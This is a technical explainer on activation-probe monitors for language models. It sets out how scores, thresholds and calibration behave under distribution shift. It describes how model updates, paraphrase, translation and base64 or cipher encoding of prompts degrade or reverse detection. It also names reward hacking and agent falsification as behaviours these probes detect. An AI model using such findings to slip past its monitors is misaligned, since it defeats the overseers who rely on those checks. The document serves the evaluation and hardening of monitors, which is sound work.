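# Ranking and calibration failures of probe-based monitors under distribution shift

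## Probes, scores and alarms

A probe-based monitor is a detector that runs alongside a language model. While the model processes a text, the monitor turns numbers from inside the model into a score and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. Companies and researchers build these monitors to detect behaviour they want to stop or review, such as requests for help with cyberattacks, deception by AI agents and cheating on tests. A monitor that does well on its builders' test data can do much worse on other data, and the reasons vary.

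### From activations to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that activations hold rich information about a model's computations but are opaque to human readers.

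A probe is a small classifier that picks out one property from activations. The simplest kind is linear:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by its matching weight and adds up the results. With h = (2, −1, 3), w = (0.5, 1, 0.4) and b = −0.2, the score is 1 − 1 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Many probes then apply a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the score looks like a probability. The sigmoid never changes which of two scores is higher. Its output can be read as a probability only if the probe is well calibrated.

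To find w and b, a developer collects texts with known labels, runs them through the language model, keeps the activations from a chosen layer and adjusts w and b until harmful texts score high and benign ones score low. The language model doesn't change. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, did this for conversations that could lead to serious harm. They had GPT-4o write the training texts and took activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers.

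A linear probe gives one score per token, but the label usually belongs to a whole conversation, so the developer needs an aggregation rule to turn many scores into one. Suppose five tokens have scores −2, −1, 4, −1 and 0. Their mean is 0, their maximum is 4 and the last score is 0. If the alarm threshold is 1, only the maximum triggers an alarm. A compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest average, which is 1.5 here for windows of two tokens. An attention probe instead takes a weighted average and learns from the training data how to weight each token.

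The best of these rules depends on the property being detected. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from the rules that use every token (the mean and two kinds of weighted average), and consistently poor ones from the last token alone. Their explanation is that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. A maximum suits properties that show up in a few words, but one stray token can determine the result. To guard against this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) averaged token scores over a sliding window in *Constitutional Classifiers++* when they trained probes for Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

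A monitor is a probe together with its aggregation rule and the threshold that triggers the alarm. The response to an alarm is a separate choice. The system can block an answer, halt an agent, or just send the case to a slower and more accurate classifier. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a linear probe screens every exchange and passes on the suspicious ones, so a false alarm at that stage uses some computing time and the user never notices it.

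### Why developers use probes

The main attraction of probes is that they are cheap to run. Having another language model check every conversation could double the bill if the second model is about as capable as the one it checks, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). A probe reuses activations that the monitored model already computes, so the only extra work is running the probe itself. McKenzie and colleagues put the saving at about six orders of magnitude compared with medium-sized language models that perform comparably.

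To detect misuse, Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise prompts asking for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind drew on their findings when it deployed misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes are also used to detect reward hacking, where a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a bug in the grader. The probes in Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) caught cases that language models checking the agents' written reasoning had missed, and *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that the signal in the model's activations often appears before the hack is visible in the final output.

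### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a monitor has scored ten conversations, and people have since established which were harmful.

- Harmful: 4.1, 3.2, 2.0, 1.1, −0.6
- Benign: 1.5, 0.2, −1.4, −2.3, −3.4

The true-positive rate (TPR, also known as recall) is the share of harmful cases that trigger an alarm. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that trigger one. Both depend on the threshold.

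| Threshold | Harmful cases flagged | TPR | Benign cases flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 1.3 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 1.0 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| −1.0 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, but one can rise without the other. Lowering it from 1.3 to 1.0 catches another harmful case without adding a false alarm, because no benign score lies between those values. Lowering it further to −1.0 catches the last harmful case but adds another false alarm.

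The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. It starts at the corner where nothing triggers an alarm and ends at the corner where everything does. The higher it climbs before it moves right, the better the monitor separates the groups, and the area under it (AUROC) is a common one-number summary. The curve depends only on the order of the ten cases, so doubling every score or adding 100 to all of them would not change it. A deployed monitor, however, operates at a single point on the curve, set by its threshold.

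A small change in a monitor's false positive rate (FPR) can greatly change how many cases it detects. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests a probe for falsification on the records of AI agents at work. With the threshold set at a 2% FPR on neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the records that contained falsification, but at 1% it detected only 18.9%. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% FPR, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They concluded that neither their probes nor most of the language-model monitors could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, although a probe could still serve as a first filter with a much looser threshold.

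The reason to insist on an FPR as low as 1% is the base rate, the share of harmful cases in the whole stream. In the example, half the cases are harmful, and at a threshold of 1.0 four of the five alarms are real. If the same monitor saw 10,000 conversations of which only 10 were harmful, and both error rates stayed the same, it would catch 8 of the 10. It would also flag 20% of the 9,990 benign conversations, or 1,998 false alarms, so about one alarm in 250 would be real. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms, but fewer than half of all alarms would be real if the monitor still caught 8 harmful conversations.

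Developers usually have plenty of benign text and few real attacks, so they often set the threshold on control data, meaning benign examples set aside for this purpose. For a 1% FPR on 1,000 control conversations, the developer places the threshold so that only the ten highest scores reach it. This method needs no harmful examples, but it doesn't show how many harmful cases the monitor will catch. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their language-model classifiers this way, at an FPR of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

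Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates on validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. False alarms on harmless questions about computer security, which are easy to confuse with attacks, counted for much less. These weights reflect a judgement about which mistakes are tolerable in a product. Both methods assume that a threshold chosen on one dataset will suit the next.

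### When the data change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a monitor was built on and the data it is used on. Shifts are normal in deployment because a monitor can't be built on conversations that haven't happened yet.

The most familiar kind of shift is a change of topic or wording. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on text written by GPT-4o and tested them on medical notes, mental-health conversations and requests involving software tools. The benign data can change too. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then tested on coding prompts. A probe may have learned to respond to features that accompanied harm in its training texts, such as a certain tone or technical vocabulary. In the new texts, those features may be common among harmless requests or missing from harmful ones.

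Inputs can also get longer. In Kramár and colleagues' data, the short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long benign prompts, padded with whole code repositories, averaged more than 900,000. Length especially affects the aggregation rule. Averaging token scores can hide a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely, since a single stray high score can trigger one. Training on long inputs raised training costs 22-fold, so Kramár and colleagues looked for probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

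Agent work differs from chat in content and structure. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, calling tools and reading what they return. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe for the moment when an agent gives in and leaks information. Episodes in which the agent refused contained a median of 23 scored calls, each of which could have triggered a false alarm. A threshold that rarely causes a false alarm on a single call may therefore cause one in many tasks. Gao (2026) shows in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the error rate per call does not determine the chance of at least one alarm per task.

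The last case can occur even when the texts stay the same. When a developer updates the language model, the same prompt produces different activations, but the old probe still applies the same weights to them. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, isolated this effect by holding the prompts fixed and swapping the model. They set a threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts and kept it after the swap. In the worst case, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which means flagging about one harmless prompt in seven. The ranking of harmful above benign prompts barely changed, with AUROC shifting by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 main comparisons.

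Some model updates do damage the ranking. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tests old probes after fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and after quantization (storing the model's weights with less precision). Quantization rarely did much harm, but fine-tuning caused a large drop in AUROC in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. When Shire and Kim applied that benchmark's criteria for a stale probe to their own comparisons, which used publicly released models, none counted as stale. Knowing that a model was updated is therefore not enough to tell what has gone wrong with the monitor. The same is true of knowing that prompts were reworded. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) finds that rewriting prompts can make the threshold unreliable without destroying the ranking, and that stronger rewrites can destroy the ranking too.

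The ten conversations from before show why the difference matters. Suppose a shift adds 3 to every score. At the old threshold of 1.0, the monitor now flags all five harmful cases and three of the five benign ones, so its FPR has tripled from 20% to 60%. But the order of the cases hasn't changed, and moving the threshold to 4.0 restores the original 80% detection rate and 20% FPR. Suppose instead that the harmful cases' scores fall until they are mixed in with the benign ones. Then moving the threshold only trades misses for false alarms. In both situations the monitor would seem to have stopped working, and someone looking only at the alarms may not be able to tell whether it has lost the order of the cases or just needs a new threshold.

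## Ranking, calibration and threshold transfer

After a distribution shift, a monitor's developers need to check its ranking (whether harmful cases still score above benign ones), calibration (whether a score of 0.8 still means an 80% chance of harm) and threshold transfer (whether the old threshold still gives the old error rates). *Measuring the Wrong Thing* evaluates these properties separately because each can fail while the others remain useful.

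### Ranking

Draw one harmful case and one benign case at random, and call their scores S⁺ and S⁻. Then

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. Because ties get half credit, a score with no information about the label always has an AUROC of exactly ½, as *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) points out. An AUROC below ½ means that harmful cases tend to score lower than benign ones.

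On a test set, AUROC is the fraction of harmful-benign pairs in which the harmful conversation scores higher. The ten conversations in the previous section form 25 such pairs, and the harmful conversation scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/25 = 0.88.

The proof that only the order of the scores matters takes two lines. Suppose a strictly increasing function g transforms every score:

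1. S⁺ > S⁻ exactly when g(S⁺) > g(S⁻), and S⁺ = S⁻ exactly when g(S⁺) = g(S⁻).
2. Both probabilities in the definition therefore stay the same, and so does the AUROC.

The function must be strictly increasing because ties can change the result, as *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) notes. Rounding the ten scores to whole numbers turns two correctly ordered pairs into ties and lowers the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.84. The proof also shows that no strictly increasing rescaling will improve a poor AUROC, and *proxymate* (2026) concludes that the score itself needs replacing, for example through retraining or new features.

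*Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes AUROC as a measure of potential predictive ability. Whether a monitor achieves that potential depends on how its operators use the scores.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

for every value s that it takes, where Y is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a benign one. Among conversations that score 0.8, 80% should be harmful. Squaring a calibrated score ruins this without changing the order. Conversations that scored 0.5 now score 0.25, but half of them are still harmful.

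The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between the score and the true frequency of harm at that score. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) writes it as E|E[Y | S] − S|. Few cases share exactly the same score, so evaluators usually sort cases into bins, compare the average score in each bin with the share of harmful cases there, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example with 30 cases in five bins. One bin holds seven cases with an average score of 0.77, but only two (29%) are positive, a gap of 0.48. The other gaps are smaller, and the ECE is 0.19.

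Binning can hide calibration errors. Suppose half of all cases are harmful, and a monitor scores every harmful case 0.51 and every benign case 0.49. Calibrated scores would be 1 and 0, so the true ECE is 0.49. But if both scores fall in one bin from 0.4 to 0.6, the bin's average score is 0.50 and its harmful share is 50%, so the estimated ECE is zero. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that binned estimates are also biased and sensitive to the number of bins. It also notes that no estimator of a squared-error version of the ECE can guarantee accuracy without assumptions about the data.

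A low ECE is also easy to get when harm is rare. If 10 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, a monitor that always outputs 0 has an ECE of 0.001 but misses all 10. On more balanced data, ECE can reveal a real failure. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), for example, it rose from 0.023 within a subject domain to 0.156 across domains.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average of (S − Y)², so lower is better. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, split it into parts:

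Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination measures how well the score separates higher-risk from lower-risk cases. The uncertainty term equals π(1 − π), where π is the base rate, so it is 0.25 when half the cases are harmful and 0.0099 when 1% are. A lower Brier score can therefore result from better calibration, better discrimination or rarer harm.

To find out what kind of miscalibration they have, evaluators can fit a line on the scale of log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)):

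log-odds of harm = a + b × log-odds of the score

Here a is the recalibration intercept and b is the slope. A calibrated score has a = 0 and b = 1. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, explain that a slope below 1 suggests scores that are too extreme and a slope above 1 suggests scores that are too moderate. For instance, with a = 0 and b = 0.5, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a true risk of 75%. A negative intercept suggests that the scores overstate the risk in general.

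A score with a = 0 and b = 1 can still be miscalibrated, because the best-fitting line through a curved relationship can have those values. The slope alone is even weaker evidence of calibration. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* reports a score that, after recalibration on its original data, had a nearly ideal slope of 0.994 on a collection of jailbreak prompts but an ECE of 0.146. Medical researchers often mistake the slope for a measure of calibration. Stevens and Poppe, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)* (2018), found that 30 of 40 papers using the slope explicitly interpreted it that way.

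### Threshold transfer

A frozen threshold t has two error rates of interest:

FPR = Pr(S⁻ ≥ t) and TPR = Pr(S⁺ ≥ t)

The threshold transfers if both rates stay the same on the new data, apart from sampling error. Applying a strictly increasing transformation g to the score S usually changes these rates, because the alarm then depends on whether g(S), rather than S, reaches t. Replacing t with g(t) restores the original rates exactly.

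Two scores can rank almost equally well and still produce very different numbers of alarms at the same threshold. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, two models of ten-year cardiovascular disease risk. In a study of two million UK patients, their AUROCs were 0.771 and 0.776. With a threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while NICE Framingham would select 206. NICE Framingham would select more because it overestimates risk, so men with a predicted risk of 20% have a lower actual risk.

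To measure how much performance a monitor loses by keeping an old threshold, evaluators can compare that threshold with an oracle threshold, which they choose using the new data's labels. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* compares the two by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of alarms that are real. A large gap means a better threshold was available. A small gap is harder to interpret, because if the ranking has collapsed, the oracle threshold also does badly.

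### A worked example

Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and harmful scores follow N(3, 1). A threshold of 1.645 gives an FPR of 5%. The threshold is 1.355 below the harmful mean, so the TPR is Φ(1.355) = 91%, where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from N(0, 1) falls below x. If S⁺ and S⁻ are independent harmful and benign scores, S⁺ − S⁻ has mean 3 and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983.

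Now suppose a shift raises every score by 1. Benign scores follow N(1, 1) and harmful scores N(4, 1). The means are still 3 apart, so the AUROC stays at 0.983. But the old threshold of 1.645 is now only 0.645 above the benign mean, so the FPR rises to 26%, while the TPR rises to 99%. Moving the threshold up by 1, to 2.645, restores the original FPR of 5% and TPR of 91%.

Suppose instead that only the benign scores rise by 1. No single function of the score can describe this change, since a benign case at 2 moves to 3 while a harmful case at 2 stays where it is. The means are now 2 apart, and the AUROC falls to Φ(2/√2) = 0.921. With the threshold unchanged, the FPR is again 26% and the TPR stays at 91%. Moving the threshold to 2.645 brings the FPR back to 5% but lowers the TPR to 64%.

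| | Original data | All scores up by 1 | Benign scores up by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.921 |
| FPR at 1.645 | 5% | 26% | 26% |
| TPR at 1.645 | 91% | 99% | 91% |
| TPR after resetting the FPR to 5% | 91% | 91% | 64% |
| Recalibration intercept | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Recalibration slope | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

An operator who measures only the FPR sees it jump from 5% to 26% in both cases and can't tell whether a new threshold will fix the monitor. The TPR and the AUROC differ between the cases, but measuring them takes labelled harmful examples from the new data. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports similar jumps on prompts from real users, where a threshold meant to give a 5% FPR gave between 11.6% and 27.2%.

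The last two rows of the table come from Bayes' rule. If half the cases are harmful, the odds of harm at a score s equal the harmful density divided by the benign density, which gives log-odds of 3s − 4.5 on the original data. A monitor that uses this formula gives calibrated probabilities on that data, such as a 95% probability of harm at a score of 2.5. When all scores rise by 1, the correct log-odds become 3s − 7.5. The old formula then overstates the log-odds by 3 at every score, and the correct probability at 2.5 is 50%. When only the benign scores rise, the correct log-odds are 2s − 4, and the probability at 2.5 is 73%.

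In this example the slope falls below 1 only when the ranking gets worse, but that isn't a general rule. Doubling the predicted log-odds of every case would halve the slope and leave the AUROC unchanged.

### Cases that separate the three properties

Suppose 1% of conversations are harmful and a monitor gives every conversation a score of 0.01. The scores are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, and their Brier score of 0.0099 looks excellent. But the AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is tied, and any threshold flags either everything or nothing. *Classifier Calibration* warns that predicting the overall class proportions for every case minimises the ECE, and recommends also reporting a measure such as the Brier score. When harm is this rare, the Brier score itself needs a reference value, such as the 0.0099 from this constant prediction.

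The score that gives harmful cases 0.51 and benign ones 0.49 has the opposite problem. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes, but its values are useless as probabilities. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) uses a score of this kind to show that calibration and ranking are independent, and calls it maximally miscalibrated, which is an overstatement. If 1% of cases are harmful, a score that gives harmful cases 0.99 and benign ones 0.98 also ranks perfectly, but its ECE is 0.97, compared with 0.49 for the first score.

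Calibration doesn't guarantee threshold transfer either. Imagine a monitor that outputs only 0.2 or 0.8, is calibrated, and raises an alarm at 0.5.

| Cases | Harmful at 0.2 | Benign at 0.2 | Harmful at 0.8 | Benign at 0.8 | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 20% |
| New data | 160 | 640 | 160 | 40 | 50% | 6% |

In both datasets, 20% of cases scored 0.2 and 80% of cases scored 0.8 are harmful, so the scores are calibrated on both. But a far larger share of cases in the new data score 0.2. The TPR falls from 80% to 50%, the FPR from 20% to 6% and the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.72. A developer who checked only calibration would miss these changes.

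The FPR can also stay the same while detection gets much worse. In the earlier example, benign scores follow N(0, 1) and the threshold is 1.645. If the harmful scores shift from N(3, 1) to N(1, 1), the FPR stays at 5%, but the TPR drops from 91% to 26% and the AUROC falls to 0.760.

A monitor can miss nearly all harmful cases even when its AUROC stays high. If the harmful scores all cluster around 1.5, just under the threshold, the AUROC is 0.933 and the TPR is close to zero. In the worked example, the AUROC was lower than this after the benign scores rose, yet the monitor still caught 91% of harmful cases at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold to just below the clustered scores would catch nearly all of them, with an FPR of about 7%. Gao measured a similar case, in which a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 over individual agent runs caught none of 38 harmful cases at a threshold fixed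 to allow 5% false alarms.

A ranking can even reverse. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* reports an AUROC of 0.228 and a recalibration slope of −0.81 on test prompts translated into Japanese, so higher scores went with a lower risk of harm. Flipping the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 0.772, which no increasing transformation can do. The paper attributes the reversal to the machine translation, which made the prompts unusually similar to one another, and doesn't count it as clean evidence that the score fails on other languages. Whatever the cause, a threshold set without checking the direction would flag mostly the wrong prompts.

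A reversal can also come from the choice of label. In the same paper, among harmful prompts disguised as jailbreaks, successful attacks tended to score below failed ones (AUROC 0.220). Yet the same score separated harmful prompts from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.803. An AUROC can therefore be interpreted only if the positive class is defined.

### When only the base rate changes

Developers often test monitors on data with many harmful cases, while real traffic contains few. Suppose only this base rate differs, and the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. This is an example of label shift. At a fixed threshold, the FPR depends only on the benign scores and the TPR only on the harmful scores. The AUROC depends on how the score of a random harmful case compares with that of a random benign one. None of these metrics depends on the proportion of harmful cases, so all three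 stay the same.

Precision does change, as the previous section showed. In the worked example, it falls from 95% when half the cases are harmful to 16% when 1% are.

Calibration breaks too, and by a predictable amount. If the base rate goes from p to q, then

new odds = old odds × [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)]

Lowering the base rate from 50% to 1% divides all odds by 99. A score of 0.9 should then become about 0.08, and a score of 0.99 should become 0.5. The correction keeps cases in the same order because it multiplies all their odds by the same positive number, as *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) notes. Tasche gives an equivalent formula that is popular in credit risk management, where banks adjust estimated default probabilities to their current borrowers. An estimate of the new base rate can be enough. In an example in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for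 classification under label shift* (2021), a correction based on estimated class shares restored almost perfect calibration.

Dividing the odds by 99 subtracts 4.6 from the log-odds, so the recalibration intercept becomes −4.6 while the slope stays at 1. In the worked example, raising all scores by about 1.5 would change the intercept and slope in the same way. The two changes call for different responses, because the old threshold still has an FPR of 5% after the base rate changes but an FPR of about 45% after the scores rise. Measuring the threshold's FPR on fresh benign data can distinguish the two.

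The Brier score depends on the share of each class, so it can improve sharply without any improvement in the monitor (Prati and Johari, 2026, *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*). If the average squared error is 0.30 on harmful cases and 0.01 on benign ones, the Brier score is 0.155 when half the cases are harmful and 0.013 when 1% are. The area under the precision-recall curve, which some researchers prefer to AUROC when harm is rare, also changes with the base rate. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out that the precision-recall area being lower when harm is rare doesn't show that AUROC overestimates performance, because the two measure different things.

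Evaluators can remove the effect of the base rate from a comparison by weighting the cases so that harmful and benign ones count equally in every dataset. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* does this and finds, as expected, that the AUROC doesn't change. With this weighting, the threshold from the original data came within 0.006 of the oracle's F1 on one collection of jailbreak prompts for the paper's main score. For another score, it reached an F1 of only 0.420, compared with the oracle's 0.725, and a difference in base rates can't explain that gap.

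This assumes that the mix of cases within each class stays the same, and researchers have disagreed about how often that is realistic. Webb and Ting criticised ROC analysis for being unable to handle certain changes in class distributions. Fawcett and Flach replied that the criticism applies mainly to one of two types of domain, and that real problems of the other type exist.

For a monitor, the assumption can fail because "benign" covers many kinds of conversation. Suppose the FPR is 1% on ordinary chats and 20% on questions about computer security. If security questions make up 10% of benign traffic, the overall FPR is 2.9%. If their share grows to 30%, the overall FPR rises to 6.7%, even though the FPR on each kind of conversation is unchanged.

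Correcting only for a change in the base rate can make a model's predictions worse. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing coronary artery disease that was developed on data from patients, 31% of whom had the disease. Other researchers tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% of patients had it. The higher base rate alone should have made the model's predictions too low, but they were too high (calibration intercept −1.04) and too extreme (calibration slope 0.63). Raising them to match the higher base rate would have made the overestimates worse. Tasche offers a partial check. If the AUROC has changed by more than chance can explain, the base rate can't be the only thing that changed. But an unchanged AUROC doesn't show that only the base rate changed, because raising every score by the same amount also leaves the AUROC unchanged.

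## Shifts that move scores but keep their order

In the worked example above, a shift raised every score by 1, which changed both error rates but not the ranking. A linear probe's scores all change by the same amount when a shift adds the same vector to every activation.

### A common offset

Suppose every case that would have had the activation h on the old data has h + δ on the new data, with the same δ throughout. Its score becomes

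w·(h + δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·δ

The term w·δ is the same for every case, so all scores move together and keep their order. With the weights from the first section, w = (0.5, 1, 0.4), a shift of δ = (1, 0.5, −0.5) raises every score by 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. A shift of δ = (2, −1, 0) changes no score, because 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The second vector is longer, but it is perpendicular to w, and perpendicular shifts don't affect a linear score.

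Most aggregation rules preserve the order of scores. If every token's activation moves by δ, the mean, maximum and highest window average of the token scores all move by w·δ. The exception is a probe that applies the sigmoid to each token score before averaging. Suppose conversation A has token scores of 0 and 0, and conversation B has 5 and −4.5. Their averages after the sigmoid are 0.500 and 0.502, so B ranks higher. If every token score rises by 1, the averages become 0.731 and 0.513, and A ranks higher.

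A shared offset can be a large part of a real shift, though real shifts are never completely uniform. *NEO* (2025) compares an image classifier's internal vectors for clean and corrupted images. Aligning the overall averages of the two sets made the vectors much more similar, and aligning each class separately added only a little.

Shire and Kim measured how far fine-tuning language models moved their average activation on benign prompts. After 25 training steps on a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the average had moved about 51, in units of each feature's standard deviation, and the movement's cosine with the probe's direction was 0.041. With Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, the distance was 29 and the cosine −0.001. Multiplying distance by cosine gives the movement along the probe's direction, which was about 2.1 for the safety data and −0.04 for Alpaca. Both movements were almost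 perpendicular to the probe's direction, but the one from safety training was long enough for its small component along that direction to matter. At the frozen threshold, the TPR rose by 27 percentage points after the safety training and by 4 after Alpaca. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### A change in spread

A shift can also stretch the scores. If every score s becomes c·s + d, with c positive, their order stays the same because the function is strictly increasing. In the earlier example, benign scores follow N(0, 1), harmful scores follow N(3, 1) and the threshold is 1.645. Multiplying every score by 1.5 while leaving the threshold unchanged keeps the AUROC at 0.983 but raises the FPR from 5% to 14% and the TPR from 91% to 97%.

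Extra spread does harm the ranking if it comes from noise that moves each score by its own random amount. Suppose both standard deviations rise to 1.5 while the means stay at 0 and 3. The benign scores have the same distribution as in the stretched example, so the FPR is again 14%, but the TPR falls to 82% and the AUROC to 0.921.

Stricter thresholds are more sensitive to these changes. Stretching the scores by a factor of 1.5 raises a 5% FPR to 14%, just under a threefold increase, but raises a 1% FPR to 6%, a sixfold increase. Shire and Kim found the same tendency. Their worst update multiplied the FPR by about 17 at a 1% target and by about 5 at a 5% target.

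To find out whether an offset and a stretch were enough to explain such changes, Shire and Kim adjusted the benign prompts' old scores to have the mean and standard deviation of the new ones. They compared the FPR of these adjusted scores with the real FPR after the update. In 63 comparisons with preregistered predictions, the modelled change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one 90% of the time, compared with 73% for an offset alone. Many of those rates had hardly moved, which made them easy to match. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model matched 17 and the offset alone matched 9. The model uses scores from after the update, so it explains the changes but doesn't forecast them.

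Scores can also move down. When Shire and Kim replaced version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct with version 0.2, the FPR fell to about a twentieth of its old value and the TPR fell from 74% to 37%. The AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator who tracked only false alarms would have thought the monitor had improved.

### Movements that change the order

If harmful activations move by δ⁺ and benign ones by δ⁻, the gap between their average scores changes by w·(δ⁺ − δ⁻). Any movement the two classes share cancels out. A negative change narrows the gap and usually lowers the AUROC, as when only the benign scores rose by 1.

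The direction that separates the classes can also turn. Suppose each class forms a round normal cloud in activation space with a standard deviation of 1, the centres are a distance d apart, and the probe's weights point from one centre to the other. If the line between the centres turns by an angle θ, the probe captures only d·cos θ of the distance, so

AUROC = Φ(d·cos θ/√2)

When the classes start far apart, a moderate rotation lowers the AUROC only slightly. With d = 3, the AUROC is 0.983 before the rotation, 0.967 after 30°, 0.856 after 60° and 0.5 after 90°. Beyond 90°, the ranking reverses.

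A change in the average score of unlabelled traffic doesn't show whether the scores have shifted or the share of harmful cases has changed. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) proves that the same change in the mean can require opposite responses. For example, let harmful scores follow N(1.5, 1) and benign scores N(−1.5, 1), with equal numbers of each. The overall mean is 0, and a threshold of 0 makes the fewest errors. If every score rises by 1.2, the mean and the best threshold both rise to 1.2. If each class keeps its score distribution but 90% of cases are harmful, the mean also rises to 1.2, but the best threshold falls to −0.73.

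### Rewritten, translated and encoded prompts

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* keeps the model fixed and changes the prompts. Its main score comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. The researchers insert three learned vectors near the start of the prompt and record how much attention each attention head gives them. XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, turns these measurements into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts, then froze it with a threshold of 0.5.

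They applied every transformation to both harmful and benign prompts, and their results on encoded text show why this matters. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, using base64 or simple letter-substitution ciphers, the score's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89. But a statistic that measures only how varied the characters are, and uses no model, reached at least 0.997 on the same comparison. When they encoded both classes, the score's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. The score had been detecting the encoding, and without that cue its ranking was no better than chance, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

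The other transformations kept the meaning readable. The table also includes WildJailbreak, a separate collection of jailbreak and benign prompts. The last column shows the results after the researchers moved only the threshold, using labelled examples from the new data.

| Test data | AUROC | ECE | F1 at the frozen threshold | F1 at the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
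| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| English round-trip translation | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

The paper summarizes its results as "Thresholds fail before rankings" because F1 fell further than AUROC. But the two metrics are on different scales, and the drop in AUROC from 0.985 to 0.850 is larger than it looks. If the scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, the class means would have gone from 3.1 standard deviations apart to 1.5, whereas adding the same offset to every score would have left that distance unchanged.

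F1 fell by 0.366 on WildJailbreak, and moving the threshold recovers only 0.105 of that. The remaining loss comes partly from weaker ranking and partly from a different base rate. With harmful and benign prompts weighted equally, the ECE rose from 0.036 on the original data to 0.149 on WildJailbreak, a much smaller increase than in the table. The scores could no longer be read as probabilities, but they still ranked prompts usefully, though less well than on the original data.

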